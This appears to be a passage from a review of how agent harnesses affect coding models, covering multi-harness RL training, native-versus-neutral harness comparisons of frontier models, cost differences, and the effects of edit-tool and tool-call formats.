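The training was also unusually weak. Le and colleagues replayed a fixed set of recorded attempts, whereas a model normally makes new attempts as it improves and so learns how each harness responds to its changed behavior. After training, the model's mix of searching, editing and testing was nearly the same as before. Collecting fresh attempts halfway through one run made no clear difference. No version solved much more than 10% of the tasks in any harness, so the model had few successes to learn from. The study also can't show what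 training in several harnesses contributed, because it has no model trained in only one.

### A second harness only where the first one fails

In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use a variety of harnesses to make a model better in one particular harness. They started from DeepSeek's open-source harness and had a language model diagnose failed runs and edit the harness to prevent similar failures. This produced 19 "sibling" harnesses, each addressing different failures. One sibling, for example, reminds the model to keep fetching pages of results until none are left.

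During training, the model makes eight attempts at each task in the base harness. If at least one passes, GRPO uses the group as usual. If all eight fail, several language models vote on which sibling harnesses are most likely to help with that task, and the model makes one new attempt in each of the top eight. These "rescue" attempts replace the failed group, and the model can learn from the task if some of them pass and others fail.

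The table shows average success rates in the base harness, with the 4B model first and the 9B second. AppWorld consists of everyday tasks done through the APIs of simulated apps, and SWE-Gym of real bugs from GitHub.

| Where the model made its attempts | AppWorld | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Base harness only | 49.0% / 53.3% | 22.5% / 25.6% |
| Half base harness, half Claude Code | 46.7% / 50.9% | 23.3% / 26.9% |
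| Base harness and four fixed siblings | 47.8% / 52.2% | 24.4% / 27.7% |
| Base harness, with a second try there after total failure | 51.9% / 54.8% | 23.3% / 26.9% |
| Base harness, with rescue in siblings | 56.9% / 62.3% | 28.8% / 32.5% |

Simple mixing lowered the AppWorld scores by 1.1 to 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the share of groups that contained both a success and a failure. For the 4B model, that share was 64.7% with the base harness alone and 79.4% with rescue, while the mixtures stayed close to the base harness's figure. Mixing thus gave the model less practice with the harness used in the test and few additional useful comparisons.

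They measured this only on AppWorld, so the rise of 0.8 to 2.1 points on SWE-Gym needs another explanation. One possibility is that the untrained models solved far fewer SWE-Gym tasks, so all the attempts at a task in a single harness failed more often, which gave a second harness more chances to add a success. The rise could also be noise, since even the rescue scores varied by about 1.5 points between runs.

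Zhang and colleagues then ran the 4B models in Claude Code and OpenClaw without further training. On both AppWorld and SWE-Gym, the rescue-trained model solved more tasks within three attempts than the models trained by ordinary GRPO or by mixing. It beat the mixed model even in Claude Code, where the mixed model had made half of its training attempts. The rescue-trained model still did worse in both outside harnesses than in its own.

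### Why the results differ

Varied RL helped a lot in Bai and colleagues' experiment, made almost no measurable difference in Le and colleagues', and sometimes did harm in the other two. The results probably differ partly because some models had more chance to learn than others. Bai and colleagues' GRPO runs used 38,400 fresh attempts, compared with about 9,600 in the HarnessBandit runs and 2,560 in each fixed mixture in *Harness-S*. When there are few attempts, each new harness reduces practice in the others before the model has learned much in any of them.

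How the harnesses differ also matters. Bai and colleagues gave each task two harnesses that differed in only a few components, and replacing these pairs with randomly chosen harnesses lowered the Claude Code scores by 1.2 to 2.2 points. A shuffled batch of six products doesn't control the differences in this way. How rewards are grouped could matter too. The mixtures in *Harness-S* pooled rewards across harnesses, as do Cross and, according to Le and colleagues, HarnessX, while *ClawGym II* normalizes within each harness. The gains in Le and colleagues' experiment were too small to show whether the grouping matters when training is more effective.

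The experiments with clear gains from harness variety used workspace and assistant tasks, so they are weaker evidence about coding agents. The evidence from repository bug fixing consists mainly of Le and colleagues' tiny effects and the SWE-Gym results. All the models are small, with 2 to 30 billion parameters. Variety may help a larger model less if it already adapts well, but a frontier developer can also afford enough attempts in every harness for variety to help.

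### From a gap back to the training environments

After GRPO in one harness, Bai and colleagues' 30B model scored 13.8 points lower on ClawGym-Bench in Claude Code than in the base harness. After GRPO in 18 harnesses, the gap was 10.0 points. A tester who saw only one of these gaps would have little idea whether the model had been trained in one harness or many.

A low score in a harness doesn't show that the model never trained there. Le and colleagues' Cross model trained in both OpenHands and Aider, but it solved 10.3% of the tasks in OpenHands and only 2.7% in Aider. Most of that gap existed before training, when the model solved 8.1% and 2.6%. A high score isn't proof of training either, since the rescue-trained model succeeded in Claude Code without having trained in it.

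Controlled changes to a familiar harness showed the difference between single-harness and varied training far more clearly than a switch to Claude Code did. The 30B model trained in a single harness lost 11.7 points when moved from the base harness to new combinations of its components, while the 30B model trained in varied harnesses lost 1.0. The 4B model trained in the best single harness came within about a point of its varied counterpart in Claude Code but was 5 points behind it in the new combinations.

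## Frontier models in their own and in other harnesses

The models in the training experiments had about 30 billion parameters or fewer. Frontier models are far larger, and outsiders can't retrain them in a harness of their choice. Outsiders can only compare how a finished model performs in its native harness and in others. Several groups did this in 2026 with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

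### How far scores move when no harness is native

A model's score can differ by several points between harnesses its developer did not help build. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev of Sentient Labs ran two models in three third-party harnesses. Each model attempted the same 50 tasks once in each harness. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench.

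| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% |
| OpenHands SDK | 50% | 46% |

MiniMax has the largest gap, 8 points between OpenCode and Goose, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. Qwen's gap between the same two harnesses is 2 points, which is 6 points smaller. If MiniMax's developer had also built OpenCode, those 6 points would have looked like a native advantage.

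An uneven turn limit may explain much of the difference. Vats and Golev stopped Goose after 40 turns but couldn't set the same limit in OpenCode. In Goose, MiniMax failed 8 tasks because it ran out of turns, and Qwen failed 1 for the same reason. Ordinary differences between harnesses can therefore easily produce a native advantage of about 6 points on 50 tasks.

### Claude and GPT models in native and neutral harnesses

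Arjmandi tested Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a native harness and a neutral one. The native harness was Anthropic's agent kit for Claude and OpenAI's Codex kit for GPT-5.5, and the neutral harness was deepagents for both. Each model made two attempts at each of 80 private tasks in each harness.

| Model | Native | Neutral | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
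| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither gap is distinguishable from zero, but the test doesn't show that the harnesses are equivalent. The Opus interval is consistent with the native harness being up to 7 points better or 10 points worse.

These gaps are also raw, because no other model ran in either native harness. If Anthropic's harness were 5 points worse than deepagents for a typical model, a gap of −1.25 would mean a native advantage of almost 4 points.

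The choice of tasks may have slightly biased the result. Arjmandi first ran all 256 tasks in the suite with the two native pairings, Opus in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The final 80 consist of all 24 tasks on which the pairings disagreed, 28 that both solved and 28 that both failed. The screening scores imply that GPT-5.5 solved 17 of those 24 and Opus only 7. If some of Opus's failures were peculiar to Anthropic's harness, such tasks are more common in the final 80 than in the full suite. That would make Anthropic's harness look worse and, by the same reasoning, Codex look better. Both gaps are in the direction this bias would produce, though they are small enough to be chance.

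The Opus average combines two opposite results. Opus scored 9.0 points lower in the native harness on the 61 repository tasks (37.7% against 46.7%, interval −17.2 to −0.8) but 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest problems (84.2% against 60.5%, interval +2.6 to +44.7). When Arjmandi shuffled the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks, a split this large appeared in about 0.3% of the shuffles.

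The split is less certain than that figure suggests, because Arjmandi chose the division after seeing the data and could have divided the tasks in other ways. The lead on contest problems is four and a half tasks. GPT-5.5 showed no similar split. It solved every contest problem in both harnesses and scored 1.6 points higher in Codex on repository tasks. Harness-specific training would also be an odd explanation for the split, since it should help most with the repository work that coding harnesses are sold for.

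*HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from UC Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and the model-ranking company Arena, made a larger comparison, running seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Claude Code is native to four of the models (Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and Codex to two (GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna). None of the three harnesses is native to the seventh, Kimi K3. Each pairing of model and harness made three attempts at 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of relatively self-contained bug fixes, and at 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with at most 100 turns per attempt.

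*The Harness Margin Opportunity* (Tunguz, 2026) reports no statistically significant difference in success in any of 42 comparisons, which covered seven models, three pairs of harnesses and two benchmarks. But 30 tasks is a small sample. If two harnesses get different results on 20% of the tasks, the 95% interval for the difference in their success rates is about ±16 points for a single run, and three attempts per task narrow it only somewhat. Some of the tasks were also too easy to separate the harnesses. Fable 5 passed about 97% in all three (Fuentes Leone, 2026, *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness*).

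The same runs could support a more sensitive test: the Claude models' average score gap between Claude Code and Codex, minus the GPT models' average gap between the same two harnesses. The result is the Claude models' average advantage in Claude Code plus the GPT models' average advantage in Codex. Small effects in the same direction could show up in this sum even if none of the 42 separate comparisons reached significance.

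### A native advantage for Claude Opus 5.5

Liu and Han's results allow such a subtraction. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 and six models from other developers in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, without internet access. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted the 447 easier ones.

Opus 5.5 scored about the same in all three harnesses. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the 391 easier tasks that it completed in all three harnesses, it scored 95.1%, 93.1% and 93.4%, respectively.

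The table below shows Opus's gap minus the other models' average gap. A positive gap means the model scored higher in Claude Code. The margins are approximate 95% intervals, derived from Liu and Han's published intervals assuming the errors are independent.

| Tasks | Claude Code compared with | Opus 5.5's gap | Other models' average gap | Native advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | mini-SWE-agent | −1.5 | +0.8 | −2.3 (±9) |
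| Hard | OpenCode | −3.7 | +2.4 | −6.1 (±5) |
| Easier | mini-SWE-agent | +2.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 (±3) |
| Easier | OpenCode | +1.8 | +3.5 | −1.7 (±3) |

Three of the four estimates are negative. Only one, −6.1, has a margin that excludes zero, and it would mean that Opus does unusually badly in its own developer's harness. That estimate deserves little weight because Opus ran only once in OpenCode and the raw gap is less than two tasks. The compatibility layer between Claude Code and other developers' models can't explain the negative estimates, since any harm it does would raise them.

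The estimate in the last row depends heavily on one reference model, Qwen3.8-27B, which had truncated replies in OpenCode. Without that model, the estimate changes from −1.7 to about +0.5.

The best evidence for a native advantage is Opus's 2.5-point lead in Claude Code over mini-SWE-agent. Opus already solves 93% of the tasks, so it has few points left to gain. In log-odds, the lead is 0.36, which would lift a model from 50% to about 59%. But the two harnesses' results differ on just 14 tasks, of which Opus solved 11 only in Claude Code and 3 only in mini-SWE-agent. The difference is not significant after Liu and Han correct for testing three pairs of harnesses (*p* = 0.17).

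Liu and Han also test for equivalence, which Arjmandi's data could not establish. They check whether a gap's 90% interval lies entirely within a chosen margin, such as ±5 points. If it does, the data exclude any gap larger than the margin at the usual 5% level. All three of Opus's gaps on the easier tasks pass this test at ±5 points. Averaged over the four models, the gap between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent is 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Liu and Han first set the margin at ±10 and tightened it to ±5 after the larger task set had run, but the intervals don't depend on the margin.

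The reruns show how easily a single run can mislead. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a difference that was significant even after correction. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Opus 5.5 ran the easier tasks only once in each harness, so its 2-point lead in Claude Code hasn't been checked with a rerun.

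In another experiment, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a September 2025 release of Claude Code, which predates the model. It solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in a current release. A year of updates, including any tuning Anthropic did for the finished model, therefore made little difference to its success, although 45 tasks are too few to rule out an improvement of several points.

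### DeepSeek and Kimi models in their developers' harnesses

Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own command-line harness. It solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, within the range of 19 to 23 that it solved in the other three harnesses. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that a "vendor's own harness on its own model buys no score advantage" (quoted in Dickson, 2026, *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*). In the newer version, they say only that the result falls inside the range, which is all that a single run on 45 tasks can support.

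DeepSeek tested the successor model much more extensively. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives scores for eight configurations on two benchmarks, with eight attempts per task on DeepSWE 1.1 and three on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also names harnesses that DeepSeek used in RL, though the list may be incomplete.

| Configuration | Named as an RL harness | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
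|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | Yes | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | Yes | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | Yes | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| Pi | Yes | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| OpenCode | Yes | 65.5% | 85.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | No | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| Codex | No | 65.6% | 84.1% |

Minimal mode gives the model one shell tool, and Standard mode starts with 26 tools. In PTC mode, the model writes small TypeScript programs that call the tools.

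DeepSeek's three modes average 70.2% on DeepSWE and 87.4% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 68.3% and 86.7% for the other five configurations, a small raw lead for the native harness. The two configurations with only a shell, Minimal mode and mini-SWE-agent, have a much larger lead over the other six, about 6 points on DeepSWE and 5 on Terminal-Bench. The simplicity of the interface seems to matter more here than who built the harness.

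DeepSeek's training harnesses would be hard to guess from these scores. OpenCode is on the list and Codex isn't, but their results on DeepSWE were nearly identical. Mini-SWE-agent, which isn't on the list either, came first on that benchmark. Training may still have helped there, because Mini-SWE-agent closely resembles Minimal mode, in which DeepSeek did a large amount of RL. Results from the fine-tuned models also suggested that training in a similar harness can be enough.

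However, even this model doesn't always score higher in a bare shell. DeepSeek measured it 8.7 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, but on Liu and Han's hard tasks it scored 14 points higher in OpenCode. The two tests used different tasks, OpenCode versions and effort settings, any of which could explain the reversal.

DeepSeek's own curves show how much the effort setting can matter. At the lowest effort on DeepSWE, the model scored lower in Minimal mode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent. Its Minimal mode score rose the most as effort increased, and overtook its Claude Code score. Testers using different effort settings could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the native harness is better than Claude Code.

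Kimi K3 solved fewer tasks in its native harness than in Codex or Claude Code. Runta, which sells infrastructure for running agents, tested the model in twelve configurations of nine harnesses, with one attempt at each of 30 tasks. K3 solved 20 tasks (66.7%) in Codex, 19 (63.3%) in Claude Code and 17 (56.7%) in Moonshot's own Kimi Code. The three-task gap between Codex and Kimi Code can't be statistically significant. Even if those three were the only tasks with different outcomes, chance alone would produce a split this one-sided a quarter of the time.

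K3's lowest score was 15 tasks, in both Hermes and OpenCode. Of the two, only Hermes is on the second-hand list of harnesses that Moonshot trained in. A low score again doesn't reliably show which harnesses were missing from training.

Runta's test also provides a rough reference for DeepSeek's harness, because K3 ran in the same three modes. K3 averaged 58.9% in DeepSeek's harness and 60.0% in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. DeepSeek's model scored higher in its own harness than in those four, by 3.5 points on DeepSWE and 1.6 on Terminal-Bench. Adding K3's 1.1-point deficit to those leads suggests a native advantage of 4.6 points on DeepSWE and 2.7 on Terminal-Bench. This is only weak evidence, since the two models worked on different tasks and K3's averages rest on 30 tasks attempted once per configuration.

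### Cost, speed and unfinished runs

Familiarity with a harness might save a model steps without changing how many tasks it solves. Arjmandi's measurements fit that idea:

| | Opus 4.8, native | Opus 4.8, neutral | GPT-5.5, native | GPT-5.5, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time of completed runs | 392 s | 596 s | 280 s | 420 s |
| Median tool calls per session | 44.5 | 90.5 | 51.5 | 75 |
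| Runs stopped at the 20-minute limit | 1 | 32 | 0 | 7 |
| Estimated cost per solved task | $3.10–3.79 | $5.07 | $2.88 | $3.39 |

Both models did better in their native harness on every line of the table. But both also took about 50% longer in deepagents, which would be expected if deepagents were slow for any model. Without results for other models in the native harnesses, the table doesn't show whether the gap comes from a native advantage or from a slow neutral harness.

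The cost figures for Opus are also uncertain. Arjmandi withdrew earlier figures after finding that the software had counted cached tokens twice in the neutral harness. In the corrected data, 58 runs on the Anthropic account still lack a usage record. Depending on which harness the unrecorded spending came from, a solved task in the neutral harness could have cost from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much as in the native one.

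Liu and Han's data allow a fairer comparison because several models ran in the same harnesses. On the hard tasks, Opus 5.5 cost 8% more in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash cost nearly twice as much in Claude Code, while HY4-Preview and the two DeepSeek models cost less there. The change for Opus is in the middle of the group, so there is no sign that Claude Code, its native harness, saves Opus more money than it saves other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost slightly more in DeepSeek's own harness than in any of the other three.

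Much of the cost comes from text that the harness sends with every call. Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions take up about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's about 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's about 800. But a shorter preamble doesn't always make a run cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the extra steps cost more than the shorter preamble saved.

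*HarnessTax* hints at a native advantage in cost. Fuentes Leone reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi. Tunguz reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which is foreign to both harnesses, cost 71% less in Pi, so Claude Code cost about 3.4 times as much. Claude Code may therefore be less wasteful with Anthropic's own model, but two models are too few to tell, especially since the other evidence points away from a native advantage. Kimi K3, for example, was slower in Kimi Code than in Codex (7 minutes 56 seconds against 6 minutes 43 seconds for a typical solved task) and slightly more expensive.

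Large cost gaps also arise without any native harness. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, found that the harness had little effect on success, but the cost per solved task ranged from $0.35 to $0.70. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* describes a larger test, which ran 22 harnesses with five models on 62 tasks, four times each. The best-value harness was different for every model, and a task cost 1.8 to 5 times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest.

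### What leaderboards add

On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 5.2 points higher in its native harness, and Fable 5 scores 2.7 points higher in its own. These leads are larger than the native leads in most of the controlled tests, but other entries show large leads for third-party harnesses. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that coding benchmarks measure the wrong things, cites scores for Claude Opus 4.6 of 58.0% in Claude Code and 79.8% in ForgeCode, a third-party harness.

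A gap of 21.8 points against the native harness is hard to explain by training and easier to explain by how entries reach a leaderboard. The submitter usually picks the harness, its version and its settings, and has no reason to publish a weak result. A company whose product is a harness may also spend months improving it on the benchmark, while the model's developer submits a standard release. Developers can use custom harnesses too. Future AGI, an AI evaluation company, reports that Claude 3.7's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with one.

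Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also scores combinations of model and harness in its coding-agent benchmark. Having one tester run every combination avoids self-selected entries, but the settings may still differ because harnesses define turns and effort levels differently. Readers comparing the same model across harnesses would have to check that the effort, time limit, benchmark version and model version match.

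### How large could the native advantage be?

The case for a sizeable effect starts with evidence that models and harnesses interact. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates their effects on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. Liu and Han cite a preregistered study on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, that also found a significant interaction. Some vendors claim a native advantage outright. For example, Z.ai advertises that its harness ZCode beats Claude Code by 2.4 points with Z.ai's own model.

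Defenders of this view can also point to weaknesses in the tests that found no effect. Most of those tests used few tasks, and Claude models already solve nearly all the easier ones. A dependence on the native harness might show only on long, difficult work, where the model has to manage its context and recover from many errors. The comparison harnesses may also be too familiar. If Anthropic trained Claude in mini-SWE-agent as well as in Claude Code, comparing the two would not reveal any trouble Claude has with an unfamiliar harness.

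However, a model's score can depend on the harness without being highest in its native one, and the largest gaps rarely favor the native harness. Opus 4.6 did far better in ForgeCode than in Claude Code. DeepSeek's new model did best on DeepSWE in mini-SWE-agent, and K3 did best in Codex. No frontier model in the controlled tests showed losses like those of the small fine-tuned models, which fell by 25 to 39 points when Peng and colleagues swapped their harnesses.

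The second case is stronger for the models and tasks that people have tested carefully. Opus 5.5 is the best example. On ordinary bug fixes, its scores in Claude Code and the two other harnesses differ by less than 5 points. It is still quite possible that Opus and other frontier models score 2 or 3 points higher in their own harnesses. Most of these tests can't detect a gap that small, though it would be enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard.

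The size of the gaps is also a poor guide to how varied the training was. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with RL in at least six configurations, and its DeepSWE scores vary by 8.7 points across harnesses. Opus 5.5's scores vary by 2 points on the easier SWE-bench tasks, though Anthropic has not described its training harnesses in similar detail. Much of the difference probably comes from the benchmarks, since Opus's scores had little room to vary on the easier tasks. Treating a wider spread as a sign of narrower training would wrongly single out DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose varied training is better documented.

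## Tests that change only the edit tool or the call format

Replacing one harness with another changes many things at once, so a score gap between them can have many causes. Some experiments change only one part, such as the edit tool or the notation for tool calls. If a model edits files well with one tool and badly with another that does the same job, the cause has to be the form of the calls. The model may have learned one form in training, or one form may be harder to write.

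### The edit tools that OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish an edit tool for developers who build their own harnesses. OpenAI's documentation page *Apply Patch* describes a tool that creates, updates or deletes files. To change a file, the model writes a diff in V4A, the patch notation of Codex. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* gives the full grammar. The `@@` line can quote a nearby line to show where the change goes, unchanged lines start with a space, and there are no line numbers.

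Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes four commands: `view`, `create`, `insert` and `str_replace`. The `str_replace` command replaces an exact string, as Claude Code's edit tool does, and takes the arguments `path`, `old_str` and `new_str`.

Both companies say they trained their models on these tools. OpenAI recommends its exact implementation because GPT-5.3-Codex "has been trained to excel at this diff format". Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls the company's schemas "trained-in". It says Anthropic optimized Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that used these exact tools, so Claude calls them more reliably than a custom tool with the same function. Anthropic gives no figures for this difference in reliability.

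OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* reports that failed patches fell by 35% with the built-in version of `apply_patch`. That version also lets the model write the patch as plain text instead of wrapping it in JSON, so some of the gain may come from the easier notation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* still lists `apply_patch` among the model's tools, but *Using GPT-6* doesn't mention training on it.

Neither company asks developers to send a schema for its tool. Anthropic describes the schema as built into the model, but the tool adds 974 input tokens to requests for recent models, which suggests that Anthropic's servers also insert a description of it.

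The guide to GPT-5.3-Codex extends the same idea to other tools. OpenAI trained the model mainly with a terminal tool, and gets the best results from dedicated tools whose names, arguments and output resemble the underlying command. For a custom search tool, OpenAI suggests making the results look different from those of familiar tools, to keep the model from "collapsing into old habits". The format of a tool's output therefore seems to matter as well as the format of the calls. But the habits can change. When OpenAI added a dedicated `git` tool and told the model to use only that tool for git commands, the model stopped running them in the terminal.

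### Formats that are hard for most models

Most comparisons of edit formats cover three ways to write a change. The model can output the whole new file, write search-and-replace blocks (a format that goes back to Aider), or write a unified diff, the standard patch format of git. A unified diff starts each changed section with a header such as `@@ -1,2 +1,2 @@`, which means that two new lines replace the two old lines starting at line 1. The model has to get these numbers right before it writes the lines they count.

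*AiXapply* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on merging changes into existing files. The model succeeded in 56.0% of cases with unified diffs, 74.9% with search-and-replace and 91.6% when it wrote out the whole file. Many of the failed diffs had malformed headers or wrong line counts, which have little to do with whether the model understood the change. Writing the whole file took about 3,700 tokens and 109 seconds, compared with 462 tokens and 14 seconds for a diff.

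The differences can also be small. In one of its settings, *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) reports success rates within two attempts of 67.6% for whole files, 65.8% for search-and-replace and 64.0% for unified diffs. The diffs used the most tokens in that setting because a diff must repeat the old code alongside the new. The files in *AiXapply* were presumably longer, so rewriting them takes more tokens.

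An edit format can cause failures even when no model is involved. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) used a program to write known correct edits in several formats and then applied them. All 97 unified diffs worked, but 11 of the search-and-replace edits failed because the search text occurred more than once in the document. A model could avoid some of these failures by quoting more context, but the experiment shows that a difference in results between two edit tools isn't always due to what a model has learned.

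If nearly every model does worse with unified diffs, the gap is a harness effect and is weak evidence of how any one model was trained. *Diff-XYZ* (2025), which ran the same models with several formats, reports that search-and-replace consistently beat unified diffs, including a version with a simplified header. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) suggests that unified diffs are unnatural for language models because their training data is largely raw code, without a plus or minus at the start of each line. If so, pretraining alone could cause the gap. The results also don't carry over directly to `apply_patch`, which leaves out the line numbers.

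Signs of specialization would have to come from models that rank the formats differently. Septryana (2026) summarizes the programmer Can Bölük's test of 15 models, for which he built a format called Hashline. Each line gets a short code computed from its content, and the model refers to lines by these codes instead of copying them. With Hashline, Grok Code Fast 1 rose from 6.7% to 68.3%, and Grok 4 Fast kept its accuracy with 61% fewer tokens. Grok Code Fast 1 clearly knew how to make most of the changes, so its 6.7% score was almost entirely due to trouble with the format.

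A reader commenting under *Improving 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon. Only the Harness Changed* reports that OpenAI's two Codex models were the only ones that did worse with Hashline, as one would expect of models with extensive practice in another format. But the reader also reports that these models did better with string replacement than with `apply_patch`, which doesn't fit that explanation, and points out that Codex restricts the model's output to valid patches, which Bölük's test did not do. A comment is a weak source, and someone would need to rerun the test with that restriction before drawing conclusions about training.

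### Calls to tools that aren't there

A model gives much clearer evidence of what it has learned when it calls a tool that isn't in its prompt. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) examines why the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 26% on the SWE-bench leaderboard when OpenAI had published 62.4%. In the leaderboard logs, the model made 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a tool the harness didn't have. When Mavrin added the tool from Codex, these failures disappeared.

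Mavrin then searched for other tools the model might know. In one test, Mavrin gave the model 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs, without any tool definitions, and recorded which tools it tried to call. Most produced no call to any particular tool. The most frequent name, `container.exec`, appeared in 4.8% of cases. When asked to list its tools, the model named more than 170, most of them invented. Mavrin therefore kept only tools that the model both described and called, which left a small set for listing directories, searching, reading files and applying patches.

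The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified with these tools defined and messages encoded in Harmony, the format OpenAI trained it on. OpenAI's published score is 60.7%. Mavrin concludes that a mismatch with the harness also explains the larger model's 36-point gap. This is plausible, but the reproduction used the smaller model, and it changed the tools and message format together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

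The model also responded to its instructions. It stopped calling the variant `read_file` once Mavrin defined `open_file`. The position of the definitions mattered too. The model used the tools unreliably when the definitions were in the developer message, where OpenAI's guide puts them. When they were in the system message, it called the directory-listing tool in 98.6% of the relevant tests, up from 29.4% with no definition. A tester who had left the definitions in the developer message might have blamed training for a problem that moving them could fix.

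### Newer Claude models in Pi

The programmer Armin Ronacher reports a subtler failure in *Better Models* (July 2026). Pi's edit tool takes a list of changes, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added made-up fields, such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`, and Pi rejected the call. In the rejected calls Ronacher inspected, the edit itself was correct to the last byte. Older Claude models did not make this mistake.

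The failure depends heavily on context. Ronacher couldn't reproduce it with a fresh request for a single edit, but in one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the history halved the failure rate. Anthropic's strict mode eliminated the failures, apparently by preventing the model from writing any field that isn't in the schema.

Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its newer models with RL in Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool has flat arguments (`file_path`, `old_string`, `new_string`) and one optional flag. It also silently discards unknown fields and accepts several alternative names. In such a harness, a call with a stray field still edits the file and gets the full reward, so RL puts little pressure on the model to stop adding such fields. In Pi, which has no name for the optional flag, the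 model would then make one up.

The explanation fits the details well, including the variety of invented names. But Anthropic hasn't published which edit tools it uses in training, and Pi's format is harder to write. The model has to put long, escaped code inside a list inside JSON, and the extra fields appear right after that code. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why older models did better, though other changes between the generations could. A useful control would give Opus 4.8 a flat tool with Pi's field names and a nested tool with Claude Code's. If the extra fields appeared with the nested tool but not the flat one, the case for learned names would be weaker.

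This kind of failure can have little effect on a benchmark score, because a model loses only a turn if it corrects the rejected call on its next try. The HarnessTax comparison ran Opus 4.8 in both Claude Code and Pi and found no significant difference in success. That test was small, but a larger one might also have missed the problem unless it counted rejected calls.

### What happens when only bash is left

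In the bash-only runs by Fan and colleagues, Nemotron-3 30B's calls to missing tools were the most visible failure, but the full results for SWE-bench Verified show that model size is not the only factor:

| Model | All tools | Bash only | Cost per task, all tools | Cost per task, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 | $0.35 |
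| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 | $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 | $1.72 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that ready-made tools help models that are weak at bash but aren't needed by those that are good at it. Nemotron-3 550B, for example, solved significantly more tasks with bash alone, at less than half the cost and with 32% fewer calls, apparently because it combined several operations in one command.

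Mistral's result is harder to explain. Its Terminal-Bench score did not fall when it had only bash, so it isn't weak at bash in general. With all the tools available, it used bash for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on SWE-bench. With only bash, 32.8% of its SWE-bench runs ended before it had changed any file, compared with 1.2% with all the tools. It may have learned to fix repositories with dedicated tools and to do terminal work with a shell, but not to apply its shell skills to fixing repositories.

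The file tools require the model to read a file before editing it, and they check its edits for errors afterwards. The bash-only models lost this help along with the tools. As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole interface, not just the form of the calls.

### Training on many notations

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent such failures through training. Harnesses like Cline and OpenCode each have their own tool-calling conventions, and users often define more in the prompt. The Qwen Team argues that models trained with a single template tend to overfit to it, which KwaiKAT calls format overfitting.

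The templates in Qwen's training data differ in how they define the tools, how the model writes a call and how the results come back. Some use JSON and others resemble Python, TypeScript or XML. The team also designed its own XML-style format for long pieces of code. This avoids JSON's escaping, which turns every line break in the code into `\n` and puts a backslash before every quotation mark.

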